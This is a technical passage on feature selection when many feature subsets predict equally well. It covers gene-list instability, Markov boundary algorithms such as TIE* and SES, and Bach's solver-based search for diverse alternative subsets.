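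Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed those differences by applying one method to one dataset. The dataset covered 96 patients and 5,852 genes, and the outcome was whether the cancer spread within five years. The method, which had already produced a well-known list of 70 genes, ranks genes by their correlation with the outcome in a training group of 77 patients, builds a classifier from the top 70 and tests it on the other 19 patients.

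With the training group fixed, the genes ranked 71 to 140 predicted as well as the top 70. So did six other blocks of 70, the lowest of them ranked 701 to 770. Ein-Dor and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 1,000 random divisions of the patients. In more than 70% of them, at least one lower-ranked block did as well as the top 70 or better, in both training and testing. But with only 19 patients in the test group, a single extra mistake raises the error rate by about five percentage points. The blocks may therefore differ in accuracy, even though these data cannot tell them apart.

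The list also depended heavily on which patients were in the training group. Any two groups of 77 drawn from the same 96 patients have at least 58 patients in common, yet their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When Ein-Dor and colleagues used bootstrap samples to imitate independent groups, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes. (Two random lists would share 0.8.)

They attribute this to the size of the sampling error. With 77 patients, a gene's measured correlation with the outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The top genes have correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, and many others have correlations only slightly lower. In total, 1,234 genes appeared to be related to the outcome, at a threshold where one expects about 10% of such findings to be false. So many genes have similar correlations that small errors are enough to change their ranks.

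### How many patients a stable list needs

In 2006, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany, in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, estimated that two lists from separate groups would share half their genes only if each group had several thousand patients. Their model converts each correlation $r$ to

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

because the sampling error of $z$ is close to normal, with variance $1/(n-3)$ for $n$ patients, whatever the true correlation is. The model assumes that the true values of $z$ are themselves normally distributed across genes, with some variance $V$, and that the errors for different genes are independent. The stability of the list then depends on how large $V$ is compared with $1/(n-3)$.

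In one of the two breast-cancer datasets, $V$ is about 0.0045. With 77 patients, the error variance is 1/74, or 0.0135, which is three times as large. Under the model, two lists of 70 genes out of 5,852 would then share only about two genes. The bootstrap gave a higher overlap because it treats the measured correlations as the true ones, but chance makes the measured correlations more spread out. For the lists to share half their genes, the error variance must fall to about an eighth of $V$, which takes about 1,900 patients. In the other dataset, $V$ is about 0.003, and the same calculation gives about 2,800 patients.

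Jacobovic (2017), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List*, argues that Ein-Dor and colleagues' model can overestimate the number of patients needed. He proves that if the genes and the outcome are jointly normal, the model's assumption about the true correlations conflicts with its assumption of independent errors. He also simulates 20,000 independent genes, with an outcome that is the sum of 100 of them. Each of those 100 genes has a true correlation of 0.1 with the outcome and the rest have a correlation of zero, so the true correlations take only two values instead of a continuous range. The measured correlations still look normally distributed, so the data pass the check that Ein-Dor and colleagues used, but the model overestimates the number of patients needed.

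This is a good objection to the check, but real breast-cancer data probably don't have such a clear gap. In *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, Kim (2009) combined eight breast-cancer datasets into one set of 1,372 samples and measured the overlap directly. It rose linearly with sample size and averaged only 16.6% at 600 samples. If it kept rising at the same rate, it would reach one half at about 1,800 samples, which is close to what the model implies. Predictions became consistent with far fewer samples. With 300, different lists agreed on as many as 94.6% of predicted outcomes.

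### Ties that remain in large samples

Near-ties can be very common even without sampling error. Dougherty and Brun (2007), in *On the Number of Close-to-Optimal Feature Sets*, specify a population with two classes and 60 normally distributed features, divided into five blocks that imitate groups of genes regulated together. Features have a correlation of 0.8 within a block and are uncorrelated across blocks. The best set of four features takes each one from a different block and has an error rate of 4.85%. Almost 700 sets have error rates within 0.7 percentage points of this.

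The number is so large because the choices multiply, as they do with exact substitutes. When the features come from different blocks, the error rate depends only on

$$\Delta^2=\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\mu_{0j}-\mu_{1j}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2,$$

where $\mu_{0j}$ and $\mu_{1j}$ are the averages of feature $j$ in the two classes and $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation within a class. The larger $\Delta$ is, the lower the error. Replacing one feature with a slightly weaker one from the same block barely changes the sum. If four blocks each contain five features of nearly equal strength, there are already $5^4=625$ good sets.

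Telling near-optimal feature subsets apart takes a lot of data. Suppose two classifiers have error rates of 4.85% and 5.55% and give different answers in 5% of cases. It takes about 4,000 test cases for the difference in their error rates to reach two standard errors.

Dougherty and Brun doubt that larger samples would reduce the number of near-optimal sets. Small samples favour small sets because a model with many features overfits. As the sample grows, the best size grows too, and the number of candidates rises rapidly. For example, 4,000 genes have more than $10^{80}$ subsets of size 40. However, the number of candidates does not show how many perform within a given tolerance of the best.

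When Statnikov and Aliferis searched increasingly large samples of artificial gene data, the number of best-predicting gene sets fell until the samples reached about 4,500 cases, then stopped falling. They attribute the extra sets in smaller samples to a shortage of data. They think the remaining ties come from relations among the genes and the phenotype, which can make different sets equivalent, or nearly so, even in the full population.

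The number of ties levelled off between 4,500 and 30,000 cases, which suggests that limited data was not their only source. That increase in cases makes standard errors 2.6 times smaller, which would break many ties between subsets whose true difference was just too small to detect at 4,500. Most of the remaining differences are therefore probably far smaller than that, or zero.

This result is compatible with the 2006 model of Ein-Dor and colleagues, although Statnikov and Aliferis present it as evidence against that model. The model concerns whether one ranking method returns the same list each time, while the experiment measured how many sets predict equally well. With enough patients, the method would return nearly the same 70 genes every time, and the next 70 might still predict just as well.

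A common way to find alternative subsets is to repeat feature selection on many bootstrap samples and collect the different results. This relies on the selected features changing from sample to sample, so, as Statnikov and Aliferis point out, it may stop finding alternatives in a large sample even if many exist.

### Measurement and preprocessing

Some ties come from the way researchers measure and process the data, and more cases will not remove them. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the instrument for $X_1$ adds its own error, also with variance 0.05. The recorded $X_1$ is then as noisy as $X_2$, and each explains 47.6% of the target's variance, however large the sample. Together they explain 48.8%, because averaging them halves the error variance. Researchers would need a better instrument, or repeated measurements of $X_1$, to find that $X_1$ is the better feature.

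Statnikov and Aliferis list several causes of this kind in gene-expression data:

- Errors can affect a whole region of a measuring chip, so genes measured near each other share them.
- Laboratories often have to copy the RNA in a sample many times before they can measure it, and some copying methods distort the proportions.
- A tissue sample contains several types of cell. Two genes that are active in the same type will rise and fall together with the share of those cells, even if they are unrelated inside any one cell.
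- Normalization, which puts readings from different samples on a common scale, can raise the correlations between genes. If an analyst divides each reading by the sample's total, for instance, every recorded value depends on all the other genes, as with the proportions of gut bacteria.

They do not estimate how much each cause contributes, which they expect to vary with the biology, equipment and processing. Researchers can test for some of these causes by measuring the same samples with different equipment or repeating the analysis with another normalization method. If two subsets tie under one procedure but differ clearly under another, the first procedure is probably responsible for the tie.

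## Finding equivalent subsets with independence tests

Searching for the Markov boundaries themselves is more direct than resampling. Most algorithms for this use a conditional independence test to judge from data whether a feature adds information about the target beyond what other features provide.

*Feature Selection with the R Package MXM* (Lagani, Athineou and colleagues, 2016) describes a general form of the test. To check whether $X$ adds anything to a set of features $Z$, the analyst fits two models of the target, one using $Z$ and one using both $Z$ and $X$. The second model always fits the sample at least as well as the first. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least as large as the observed one if $X$ adds nothing. The algorithm treats $X$ as informative given $Z$ when the p-value is below a threshold $a$, often 0.05, and as redundant otherwise.

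### Finding the first boundary

IAMB, the incremental association Markov boundary algorithm, builds one boundary from such tests. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one most strongly related to the target, given those already chosen, until no remaining feature passes the test. It then removes any chosen feature that adds no information about the target beyond what the others provide.

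Peña, Nilsson and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Scalable and Data Efficient Learning of Markov Boundaries*, prove that IAMB finds a Markov boundary if the tests make no errors and the data have the composition property. Under this property, if two groups of features each add no information about the target to $Z$, they also add none together. Like the intersection property, it does not always hold, as Boege points out. Suppose the features are two fair coin flips and the target is whether they match. Neither flip is informative by itself, so IAMB stops without choosing either, although together they determine the target.

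IAMB can also need a lot of data. Peña and colleagues' version relies on a test only if there are at least five cases per degree of freedom. If the target and all features are binary, a test that conditions on ten features has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ degrees of freedom, so it needs 5,120 cases. HITON-PC, a related algorithm, conditions on small groups of chosen features and often needs far fewer cases. It looks only for the target's direct causes and effects, so it would leave out flu in the earlier example of a disease that causes fever. According to Lagani and colleagues, this smaller set often predicts as well as the full boundary in practice.

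### TIE*: delete some features and search again

Statnikov and Aliferis designed TIE* (for "target information equivalence") to extend a method that finds one boundary into a method that finds all of them:

1. Run a base algorithm, such as HITON-PC, on all the features to find a first boundary, $M$.
2. Delete from the data some of the features that occur in the boundaries found so far.
3. Run the base algorithm again on the remaining features.
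4. If the new subset predicts the target as well as $M$, keep it as another boundary. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are no more deletions to try.

Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, describe how TIE* chooses which features to delete. It never tries the same deletion twice. If a deletion leaves no subset as good as $M$, it also skips every larger deletion that includes the same features, because removing more features cannot restore the lost information.

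In the gene network with boundaries {A, C} and {B, C}, the search could go as follows:

| Deleted genes | Subset found among the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | {A, C} | first boundary |
| A | {B, C} | predicts as well, so keep it |
| C | {A} or {B} | predicts worse, so discard it |
| B | {A, C} | already found |
| A and B | {C} | predicts worse, so discard it |

All other deletions include C, so TIE* skips them and returns the two boundaries.

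A simpler method, iterative removal, deletes the whole first subset before it searches again. Here it would delete A and C, leaving only B, which cannot predict as well without C, so it would miss {B, C}. Iterative removal can find only subsets that share no features, so it finds just one boundary whenever the task has a strongly relevant feature.

TIE* finds every boundary if its tests make no errors and the base algorithm works on each reduced dataset. To see why, suppose it has not yet found some boundary $N$. No boundary contains another, so every boundary found so far has at least one feature outside $N$. If TIE* deletes all those outside features, $N$ remains, and the data still contain all the information about the target. The base algorithm must then return a new boundary, because every old one has lost a feature. The same argument applies until TIE* has found $N$.

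The guarantee therefore depends on the base algorithm. Peña and colleagues show that HITON-PC can wrongly keep an indirect effect of the target, even with error-free tests and faithful data. An additional check fixes this by repeating the search with each selected feature $X$ as the target and removing $X$ if the search doesn't find the original target, as it should when the two are directly linked.

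### Testing whether a second boundary exists

Sometimes an analyst only needs to know whether the boundary is unique. Wang and Wang prove that it is unique exactly when the features that belong to every boundary form a boundary themselves. If there is only one boundary, its members are the features that belong to every boundary. If those shared features form a boundary, any other boundary would have to contain it, but no boundary can contain another. In the gene network, only C belongs to both boundaries, and C alone is not a boundary, so the boundary is not unique.

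Their main algorithm is a shortened version of TIE*. It finds one boundary, then repeats the search with each of its members left out in turn. It stops as soon as the first boundary adds nothing to a new subset, which shows that the task has several boundaries. Leaving out one member at a time is enough, because any second boundary must lack at least one member of the first. A boundary of ten features therefore needs at most 11 searches.

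Wang and Wang also tried two more direct methods. The first tests whether each feature adds information beyond all the others. With little data, this test often misses a real contribution, and the method then wrongly reports several boundaries. The second collects the features that appear strongly relevant and tests whether the rest add information beyond them. If this test misses a real contribution, the method wrongly reports a unique boundary. Both errors appeared in simulations with ten features.

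The simulations also included targets that violate the composition property. On these targets, Wang and Wang's algorithm did much better with a base method that starts from all the features and removes those that add nothing. This method does not need the composition property, but its first tests condition on nearly every feature, so it would need an impractical amount of data with thousands of genes.

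### How TIE* compares with other searches

Statnikov and Aliferis tested TIE* on simulated data with 72 boundaries. Lytkin, McVoy and colleagues (2011), in *Expanding the Understanding of Biases in Development of Clinical-Grade Molecular Signatures*, describe how these arise. Every boundary contains one particular gene, $X_{10}$, and one gene from each of four lists, which have 4, 2, 3 and 3 members:

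$$1\cdot 4\cdot 2\cdot 3\cdot 3=72.$$

TIE* found all 72 boundaries and no others, both in the dataset with 30 variables and in the one with 1,000 variables and only 750 cases. Iterative removal found only one boundary, because all 72 contain $X_{10}$, which it removed along with the rest of the first boundary. The resampling methods missed many boundaries, added redundant variables, or did both.

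KIAMB, a version of IAMB that Peña and colleagues developed, makes some of its choices at random. Under the composition property and with error-free tests, each run can return any of the boundaries, so repeated runs eventually find them all. But many runs return boundaries that earlier runs found. Even if all 72 boundaries were equally likely, finding every one would take about 350 runs on average. In the experiment, KIAMB found none of them. Statnikov and Aliferis attribute this to KIAMB needing large samples, as IAMB does.

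This experiment shows that TIE* works as the theory predicts when exact substitutes exist. To see whether its subsets are useful in practice, Statnikov and Aliferis compared it with eight other methods on six cancer prediction tasks. For each task, they selected genes in one dataset and tested the resulting models in another, which came from a different laboratory or was measured with a different technology. They defined maximal predictivity for each task as the highest average AUC any of the methods reached.

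TIE* achieved maximal predictivity in five of the six validation datasets, and none of the other methods did so in more than two. In the sixth, its AUC was less than 0.009 below the maximum. The other methods' AUC was on average 0.02 to 0.03 lower in the new data than estimated from the first dataset, while TIE* showed no such drop. This is good evidence that its subsets predict well for new patients. But maximal predictivity is judged relative to the methods tested, and nobody knows the true boundaries in these datasets, so the result cannot show that TIE* found all of them.

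### SES: lists of interchangeable features

TIE* must run its base algorithm at least once for every boundary it finds. SES, short for "statistically equivalent signatures", searches only once. It keeps a list for each feature, which at first contains only that feature. As Lagani and colleagues describe it, the search works as follows:

1. Add the feature that remains most strongly related to the target given the features already selected.
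2. Look for a feature $X$ that is redundant given some group $Z$ of at most $k$ selected features.
3. Before dropping $X$, swap it with a member $Y$ of $Z$ and test whether $Y$ is now redundant. If it is, add $X$ and everything in its list to the list of $Y$.
4. Continue until every feature has been selected or dropped.

The user then builds a subset by taking one feature from each remaining list. In Lagani and colleagues' example, the lists are $\{X_1,X_4\}$, $\{X_3\}$ and $\{X_7,X_2\}$. They give $2\cdot 1\cdot 2=4$ subsets:

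$$\{X_1,X_3,X_7\},\quad \{X_1,X_3,X_2\},\quad \{X_4,X_3,X_7\},\quad \{X_4,X_3,X_2\}.$$

Lists are a compact way to describe many subsets. Five lists with 13 features in total could describe all 72 boundaries in the simulation.

However, SES tests replacements one feature at a time and never checks the complete subsets. It can therefore miss boundaries when the usefulness of a replacement depends on the other features in the subset. Suppose that a household's risk of defaulting on a loan depends on its income and spending, and that a third feature, saving, is exactly the difference between them. Any two of these features determine the third, so each of the three pairs is a boundary. If SES selects income and spending, it can list saving as a replacement for income, because saving and spending together determine income. Choosing one feature from each list then gives {income, spending} and {saving,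 spending}, but not {income, saving}.

SES can also produce a false subset. Suppose there are two records of saving, one from a bank and one from a tax office, and either could replace income or spending. If SES lists one as a substitute for income and the other as a substitute for spending, one of the resulting subsets contains only the two records of saving, which don't reveal the household's income or spending. TIE* would reject this subset because it tests each new subset as a whole.

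A small limit $k$ makes the tests more reliable, but the search can then keep a feature that is redundant only given several others. In the subscription simulation, a search with $k=1$ would keep advertising, because advertising is redundant given both usage and the time since the last upgrade, but not given either alone.

### Mistaking a small sample for equivalence

All these algorithms treat features or subsets as equivalent when a test finds no significant difference, but the sample may simply be too small to reveal one. Consider again the noisy copy from the previous section, where $X_2$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance 0.05, and $\{X_1\}$ is the only boundary. A test wrongly accepts $X_2$ as a full substitute if it fails to detect that $X_1$ adds information to $X_2$. The approximate probability of this error is:

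| Cases | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66% | 85% |
| 100 | 41% | 65% |
| 200 | 13% | 30% |
| 400 | 1% | 4% |

A lower threshold makes false findings more likely here, unlike in most tests, because the finding is that there is no difference. But if the same threshold is used to select features, raising it lets in more features that are unrelated to the target. Among 1,000 such features, about 50 pass a single test by chance at a threshold of 0.05, compared with about ten at 0.01.

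Borboudakis and Tsamardinos therefore use two thresholds. To select features, they try 100 values between $10^{-8}$ and 0.05 and keep the one that gives the best predictions on separate validation data. They use 0.05 to test equivalence.

Testing whole subsets for equivalence takes even more data. To check that two subsets contain the same information, the analyst has to fit a model to all their features together and test whether either subset adds anything to the other. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos recommend comparing the two subsets' predictions first, which takes fewer cases, and testing for equal information only if the predictions don't clearly differ.

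Two feature subsets can predict a target equally well but contain different information about it, so equal performance does not show that they are equivalent. For example, if the target is the sum of two independent features with equal variance, each feature explains half the target's variance. When it compares only performance, TIE* could accept one feature as equivalent to the other if the first search wrongly stops after one feature, although neither feature alone is a Markov boundary.

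The choice of loss can cause the same kind of error. In another of Borboudakis and Tsamardinos's examples, a binary target equals 1 with probability 0.9 when $X=1$ and 0.6 when $X=0$, and the two values of $X$ are equally common. The best guess is always 1, so accuracy is 75% with or without $X$. If TIE* compared subsets by accuracy, it would treat the empty set as equivalent to $\{X\}$. A loss that measures the quality of predicted probabilities would distinguish the two subsets.

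Errors also build up over many tests. If the first search misses a needed feature, TIE* compares every later subset with a standard that is too low. In SES, one wrong list member affects many subsets. In the simulation, adding one false substitute to the list of two would raise the number of subsets from 72 to 108, and the 36 added subsets would all be wrong.

More data do not help if the test is unsuitable. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos cite a proof that no conditional independence test is reliable for every continuous distribution, so each test needs assumptions. A test that assumes linear relations would fail in the coin-flip example, because $A$ and $B$ each improve a linear model that contains the other. Given enough cases, the search would select both and miss that they are interchangeable.

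### Many subsets in small samples, few in large ones

Lytkin and colleagues used TIE* to find gene sets that distinguish people with symptoms of a viral infection from uninfected people. The dataset had 112 gene-expression profiles, 26 of them from people with symptoms. TIE* returned 3,473 gene sets, drawn from 57 genes. In independent data, their average AUC was 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and 95% of them performed about as well as an earlier set of 30 genes. Many of these sets are therefore useful alternatives. But with only 26 cases, the tests could have missed large differences between them, so 3,473 is not a reliable estimate of the number of boundaries.

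Borboudakis and Tsamardinos found far fewer subsets in 11 larger datasets from various fields, with about 2,000 to 60,000 cases each. Seven datasets had a single solution, and the other four had 1 to 19 additional ones. The number of solutions generally rose in smaller samples from six of the datasets, and in some small samples it would have reached the millions without a limit of 1,000. Like a unique boundary, the low counts in the full datasets do not rule out many near-optimal subsets.

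The same study compared TIE* with another algorithm, TMFBS, which can also find all boundaries under suitable assumptions. TMFBS explores different choices within one stepwise search, so it can reuse earlier results, while TIE* starts each search from the beginning. On the 11 full datasets, TMFBS needed about half as many tests and found almost the same subsets. With smaller samples and more solutions, it was typically 10 to 100 times faster.

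### Recent work

In 2026, Tran (2026), in *Recovering the Reduct Family and the Core from Random Samples*, compared the data needed to find all boundaries with the data needed to find only the strongly relevant features. The proofs assume that the features completely determine the target. In one of Tran's examples, three binary features have only four possible combinations:

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Probability | Target |
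|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 − $q$ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $q$ | 0 |

The first and third rows differ only in $X_1$ but have different targets, so $X_1$ is strongly relevant. The last row shows that $X_1$ alone is not enough and needs either $X_2$ or $X_3$, so the boundaries are $\{X_1,X_2\}$ and $\{X_1,X_3\}$. However, $\{X_1\}$ looks like the only boundary until the last row's combination appears in the sample. If $q=0.001$, that combination is missing from 37% of samples of 1,000 cases.

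Tran considers this population and two others that differ only in their targets. For any of the three, 19 cases are enough to identify the strongly relevant features with 99% probability, however small $q$ is. When $q=0.001$, any method needs more than 3,900 cases to identify all the boundaries with the same reliability. In general, finding the strongly relevant features never takes more data than finding all the boundaries, and it can take far less.

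If the features determine the target, two cases that differ in only one feature and have different targets prove that this feature is strongly relevant. In noisy data, the targets could differ by chance. Tran also looked for gaps of this kind in seven real datasets and found no clear example, so it is not known how common they are.

*GEMSS* (2026) presents a method that does not use independence tests. The method is variational, meaning that it approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one, and it returns several distinct small subsets from a single fit. It is meant for data with many features, strong correlations or very few cases. On a benchmark its developers built, where the correct subsets are known and their overlap can be controlled, it consistently outperformed five other methods. Its lead over repeated runs of a randomized lasso grew as the overlap increased,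 and additional runs did not close the gap. Only a filter based on mutual information, combined with a search for alternative subsets, was competitive, and only when the subsets overlapped little, cases were plentiful and no values were missing.

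## Finding different subsets with a solver

TIE* and SES don't let an analyst choose how many subsets they return or how much those subsets differ. Bach's method lets the user set the number of subsets and the minimum difference between them, then searches for the best subsets that meet those requirements. Bach's *Leveraging Constraints for User-Centric Feature Selection* (2025) describes a case study in materials science which suggested that this approach could work. When Bach added rules expressing scientists' hypotheses about crystal defects, three of the five selected features changed, but the quality score fell by only 6.2%.

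### Fixing the difference or fixing the quality

Let $s_j$ be 1 if a subset contains feature $j$ and 0 if it does not. The list of all these choices, $s$, describes the subset $F_s$. Let $Q(s)$ be a quality score that is higher for better subsets, and $d$ a measure of how much two subsets differ, from 0 for identical subsets to 1 for subsets with nothing in common. Given an existing subset $F'$, Bach's problem is

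$$\max_s\; Q(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(F_s,F')\ge\tau .$$

One could also turn the problem round, set a floor on quality and look for the most different subset above it:

$$\max_s\; d(F_s,F')\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(s)\ge Q_{\min}.$$

Bach prefers to fix how different the subsets must be, because this leaves the feature-selection method's objective unchanged and users don't have to choose a quality threshold in advance. The resulting alternatives are the best available under that constraint, but they may not be near-optimal. If the first subset contains all the good features, the solver will still return an alternative made of bad ones.

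A small example shows how the two problems are related. Suppose six features have quality scores of 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 1, and the quality of a subset is the sum of its features' scores. The best subset of three is {9, 8, 7}, naming each feature by its score, with a quality of 24. The best alternatives to it are:

| Features that must change | τ | Best alternative | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 1/3 | {9, 8, 3} | 20 |
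| at least 2 | 2/3 | {9, 3, 2} | 14 |
| all 3 | 1 | {3, 2, 1} | 6 |

A user who requires a quality of at least 18 can change at most one feature. If the minimum is 22, there is no alternative subset. So for subsets of $k$ features, $k$ searches like Bach's are enough to find the most different subset for any minimum quality.

A floor on $Q$ guarantees near-optimal predictions only if $Q$ measures prediction quality. Most scores that a solver can handle are simpler proxies, such as each feature's correlation with the target. Whichever problem the analyst solves, they need to train a model on an alternative subset and compare its loss on held-out cases with the tolerance ε to find out whether the subset is near-optimal.

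### The limit on shared features

Bach measures difference with the Dice dissimilarity, which compares the number of shared features with the sizes of the two subsets:

$$d(F',F'')=1-\frac{2\,|F'\cap F''|}{|F'|+|F''|}.$$

Requiring this to be at least τ and rearranging gives

$$|F'\cap F''|\;\le\;\frac{1-\tau}{2}\,\big(|F'|+|F''|\big).$$

If both subsets have $k$ features, the sum in brackets is $2k$, and the condition becomes

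$$|F'\cap F''|\;\le\;(1-\tau)\,k .$$

The threshold τ is then the fraction of features that must change. With $k=5$ and $\tau=0.4$, at least two features must differ, so two subsets can have at most three in common. Because the number of shared features is a whole number, only $k$ positive values of τ need to be tried. For $k=5$, these are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

The better-known Jaccard distance is one minus the ratio of shared features to distinct features across the two subsets. Its threshold is harder to interpret. At $\tau=0.5$, two subsets of ten can share at most five features under the Dice measure, but six under the Jaccard distance.

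### Removing the products

Bach writes the problem as an integer linear program, in which the objective is a weighted sum of variables, the constraints limit such sums, and some variables must be whole numbers. A typical general-purpose solver begins by letting each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1. Solving this easier problem gives an upper limit on the quality of any real subset. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one that includes a certain feature and one that excludes it, and computes a new limit for each. It discards a branch when the limit is no higher than the quality of a subset it has already found. When no branches remain, the best subset found is provably the best possible.

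The number of features that two subsets share is

$$|F_{s'}\cap F_{s''}|=\sum_j s'_j\,s''_j .$$

If the analyst already has one of the subsets, its $s'_j$ are fixed numbers and the sum is linear. If the solver has to choose both subsets, the sum contains products of variables, which a linear program does not allow. Bach replaces each product with a new variable $t_j$, also 0 or 1, and adds three constraints:

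$$t_j\le s'_j,\qquad t_j\le s''_j,\qquad 1+t_j\ge s'_j+s''_j .$$

If both subsets contain feature $j$, the last constraint becomes $1+t_j\ge 2$, which forces $t_j$ to be 1. If either subset lacks it, one of the other two constraints forces $t_j$ to be 0. So $t_j$ always equals the product, and the limit on shared features is $\sum_j t_j\le(1-\tau)k$.

### Sequential and simultaneous search

Sequential search finds several alternatives one at a time. It first finds the best subset, as in ordinary feature selection, then the best subset that differs from the first by at least τ, then the best that differs from both by at least τ, and so on. Bach requires every pair of subsets to differ by at least τ, because a requirement on the average difference would allow two identical subsets if the others were different enough.

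Simultaneous search chooses the original subset and all $a$ alternatives together, which makes the problem much larger. With 30 features and five alternatives, the problem has $6\cdot 30=180$ choices, 450 products to replace, 1,350 constraints to define them, and 15 constraints on the differences between pairs. Sequential search instead solves six problems with 30 choices each and no products, and the last problem has only five constraints on difference. Users can also stop a sequential search as soon as the quality falls too low, whereas they must set the number of alternatives in advance for a simultaneous search.

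In return, simultaneous search can find better subsets overall. For example, with the six features from before and $k=3$, $a=2$ and $\tau=0.5$, the limit on shared features is 1.5, so two subsets may share at most one.

| Search | Subsets | Qualities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | {9, 8, 7}, {9, 3, 2}, {8, 3, 1} | 24, 14, 12 | 50 |
| Simultaneous | {9, 8, 3}, {9, 7, 2}, {8, 7, 1} | 20, 18, 16 | 54 |
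| Simultaneous | {9, 8, 1}, {9, 7, 2}, {8, 7, 3} | 18, 18, 18 | 54 |

The difference comes from which features appear twice. Three subsets of three features have nine places to fill from six features, and each pair of subsets may share only one feature, so exactly three features must appear twice and three once. The total is therefore the sum of all six scores, 30, plus the scores of the repeated features. Simultaneous search repeats the features that score 9, 8 and 7. Sequential search puts all three in the first subset, and each of the two later subsets can reuse only one of them, so it repeats the feature that scores 3 instead of the one that scores 7, and its total is four points lower.

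Neither simultaneous solution contains the best single subset, {9, 8, 7}. If near-optimal means within 10% of the best quality, the sequential search returns one near-optimal subset and two poor ones, and the simultaneous search returns no near-optimal subsets.

Simultaneous search needs a rule for combining the qualities of several subsets into one objective. Sum-aggregation adds them up, so it rates the two solutions that total 54 equally. Min-aggregation maximizes the quality of the worst subset, so it selects only the solution in which all three subsets have quality 18. The minimum is not linear, but Bach obtains it by adding one variable, $Q_*$, which the solver maximizes subject to $Q_*\le Q(s)$ for every subset.

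Min-aggregation can leave the better subsets worse than they need to be, because it counts only the quality of the worst subset. In another of Bach's examples, the scores are 11, 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1, and the user wants one alternative with at most one shared feature. The subset {11, 6, 5} has a quality of 22 and can be paired with {11, 10, 4}, whose quality is 25, or {11, 10, 1}, whose quality is 22. The lowest quality is 22 in both cases, so the solver may return either pair.

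### How the objective treats dependence

The constraints do not depend on how the user measures quality, so the same search works with many feature-selection methods. How the objective handles dependence among features affects which features are left for the alternatives.

The simplest objective adds up univariate scores, as in the examples so far:

$$Q(s)=\sum_j q_j\,s_j ,$$

where $q_j$ measures the dependence between feature $j$ and the target, for instance by mutual information. It ignores redundancy, so two copies of a good feature count twice.

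Minimal redundancy maximal relevance (mRMR) subtracts the average dependence between the selected features, $r_{ij}$, from their average score:

$$Q(s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_j q_j\,s_j-\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} r_{ij}\,s_i s_j .$$

This again contains products. Replacing each one separately would take 435 new variables for 30 features. Bach uses a more economical method with one new variable per feature, $z_j\ge 0$, and the constraint

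$$z_j\;\ge\;\sum_{i\ne j} r_{ij}\,s_i-M(1-s_j),$$

where $M$ is a large number. If the subset contains feature $j$, the last term vanishes and $z_j$ must be at least as large as that feature's total dependence on the other selected features. If the subset does not contain it, $M$ makes the right-hand side negative and $z_j$ can be zero. The objective subtracts the sum of the $z_j$, so the solver keeps each one as small as the constraints allow, and the sum equals the redundancy term.

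The fast correlation-based filter (FCBF) forbids redundant pairs. In Bach's version, the solver maximizes the univariate sum but cannot select both $i$ and $j$ if their dependence on each other is at least as strong as the dependence of either one on the target. The analyst can identify the forbidden pairs before the search starts and add the constraint $s_i+s_j\le 1$ for each. In 71% of Bach's first searches, no subset of the required size satisfied all these constraints.

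Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dependence on the diagnosis is 0.90 for radius, 0.88 for area, 0.50 for texture and 0.40 for smoothness. Radius and area have a dependence of 0.95 on each other, and every other pair has 0.10. A sequential search for two subsets of two features, with no overlap, gives:

| Objective | First subset | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Univariate | radius, area | texture, smoothness |
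| mRMR | radius, texture | area, smoothness |
| FCBF | radius, texture | area, smoothness |

The univariate objective puts both measures of size, radius and area, in the first subset. The alternative has neither and looks weak, so the user might wrongly conclude that diagnosis requires those two features. With mRMR or FCBF, each subset contains one measure of size. The mRMR scores of the two subsets are 0.60 and 0.54, whereas {radius, area} would score −0.06.

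But mRMR and FCBF can also reject two features that are needed together, such as body weight before and after a diet in the earlier example. The two weights together determine the weight lost exactly, but with correlation as the measure of dependence, mRMR gives the pair a score of 0.07 − 0.99 = −0.92 and FCBF excludes it. All three objectives evaluate features singly or in pairs, so they also fail to identify two coin flips as useful features when the target is whether the flips match.

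A wrapper would detect such combinations, but its quality score has no formula that a solver can use. The solver can therefore only supply subsets that differ enough, and a heuristic must search these for good ones.

### Importance scores as the objective

The $q_j$ can be importance scores from one model trained on all the features. Bach uses the tree gain of a decision tree this way, but treats it as a heuristic. An importance score usually measures what a feature contributes when all the others are present, and the solver's subset will lack most of them. For example, if the target is whether two coin flips match, both flips are very important in the full model. An objective that adds up the scores would give a subset with one flip half the credit of a subset with both, even though one flip alone doesn't help predict the target.

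Dependence between features causes further errors, which differ by importance score. Let the target be $Y=3X_1+X_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent with variance 1, and let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$. Suppose the fitted model happens to use $X_1$ and ignore $X_2$.

| Feature | Share of variance explained alone | Permutation importance | LOCO | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 90% | 18 | 0 | 4.5 |
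| $X_2$ | 90% | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| $X_3$ | 10% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values here divide up the target's explained variance, which is 10 in total.

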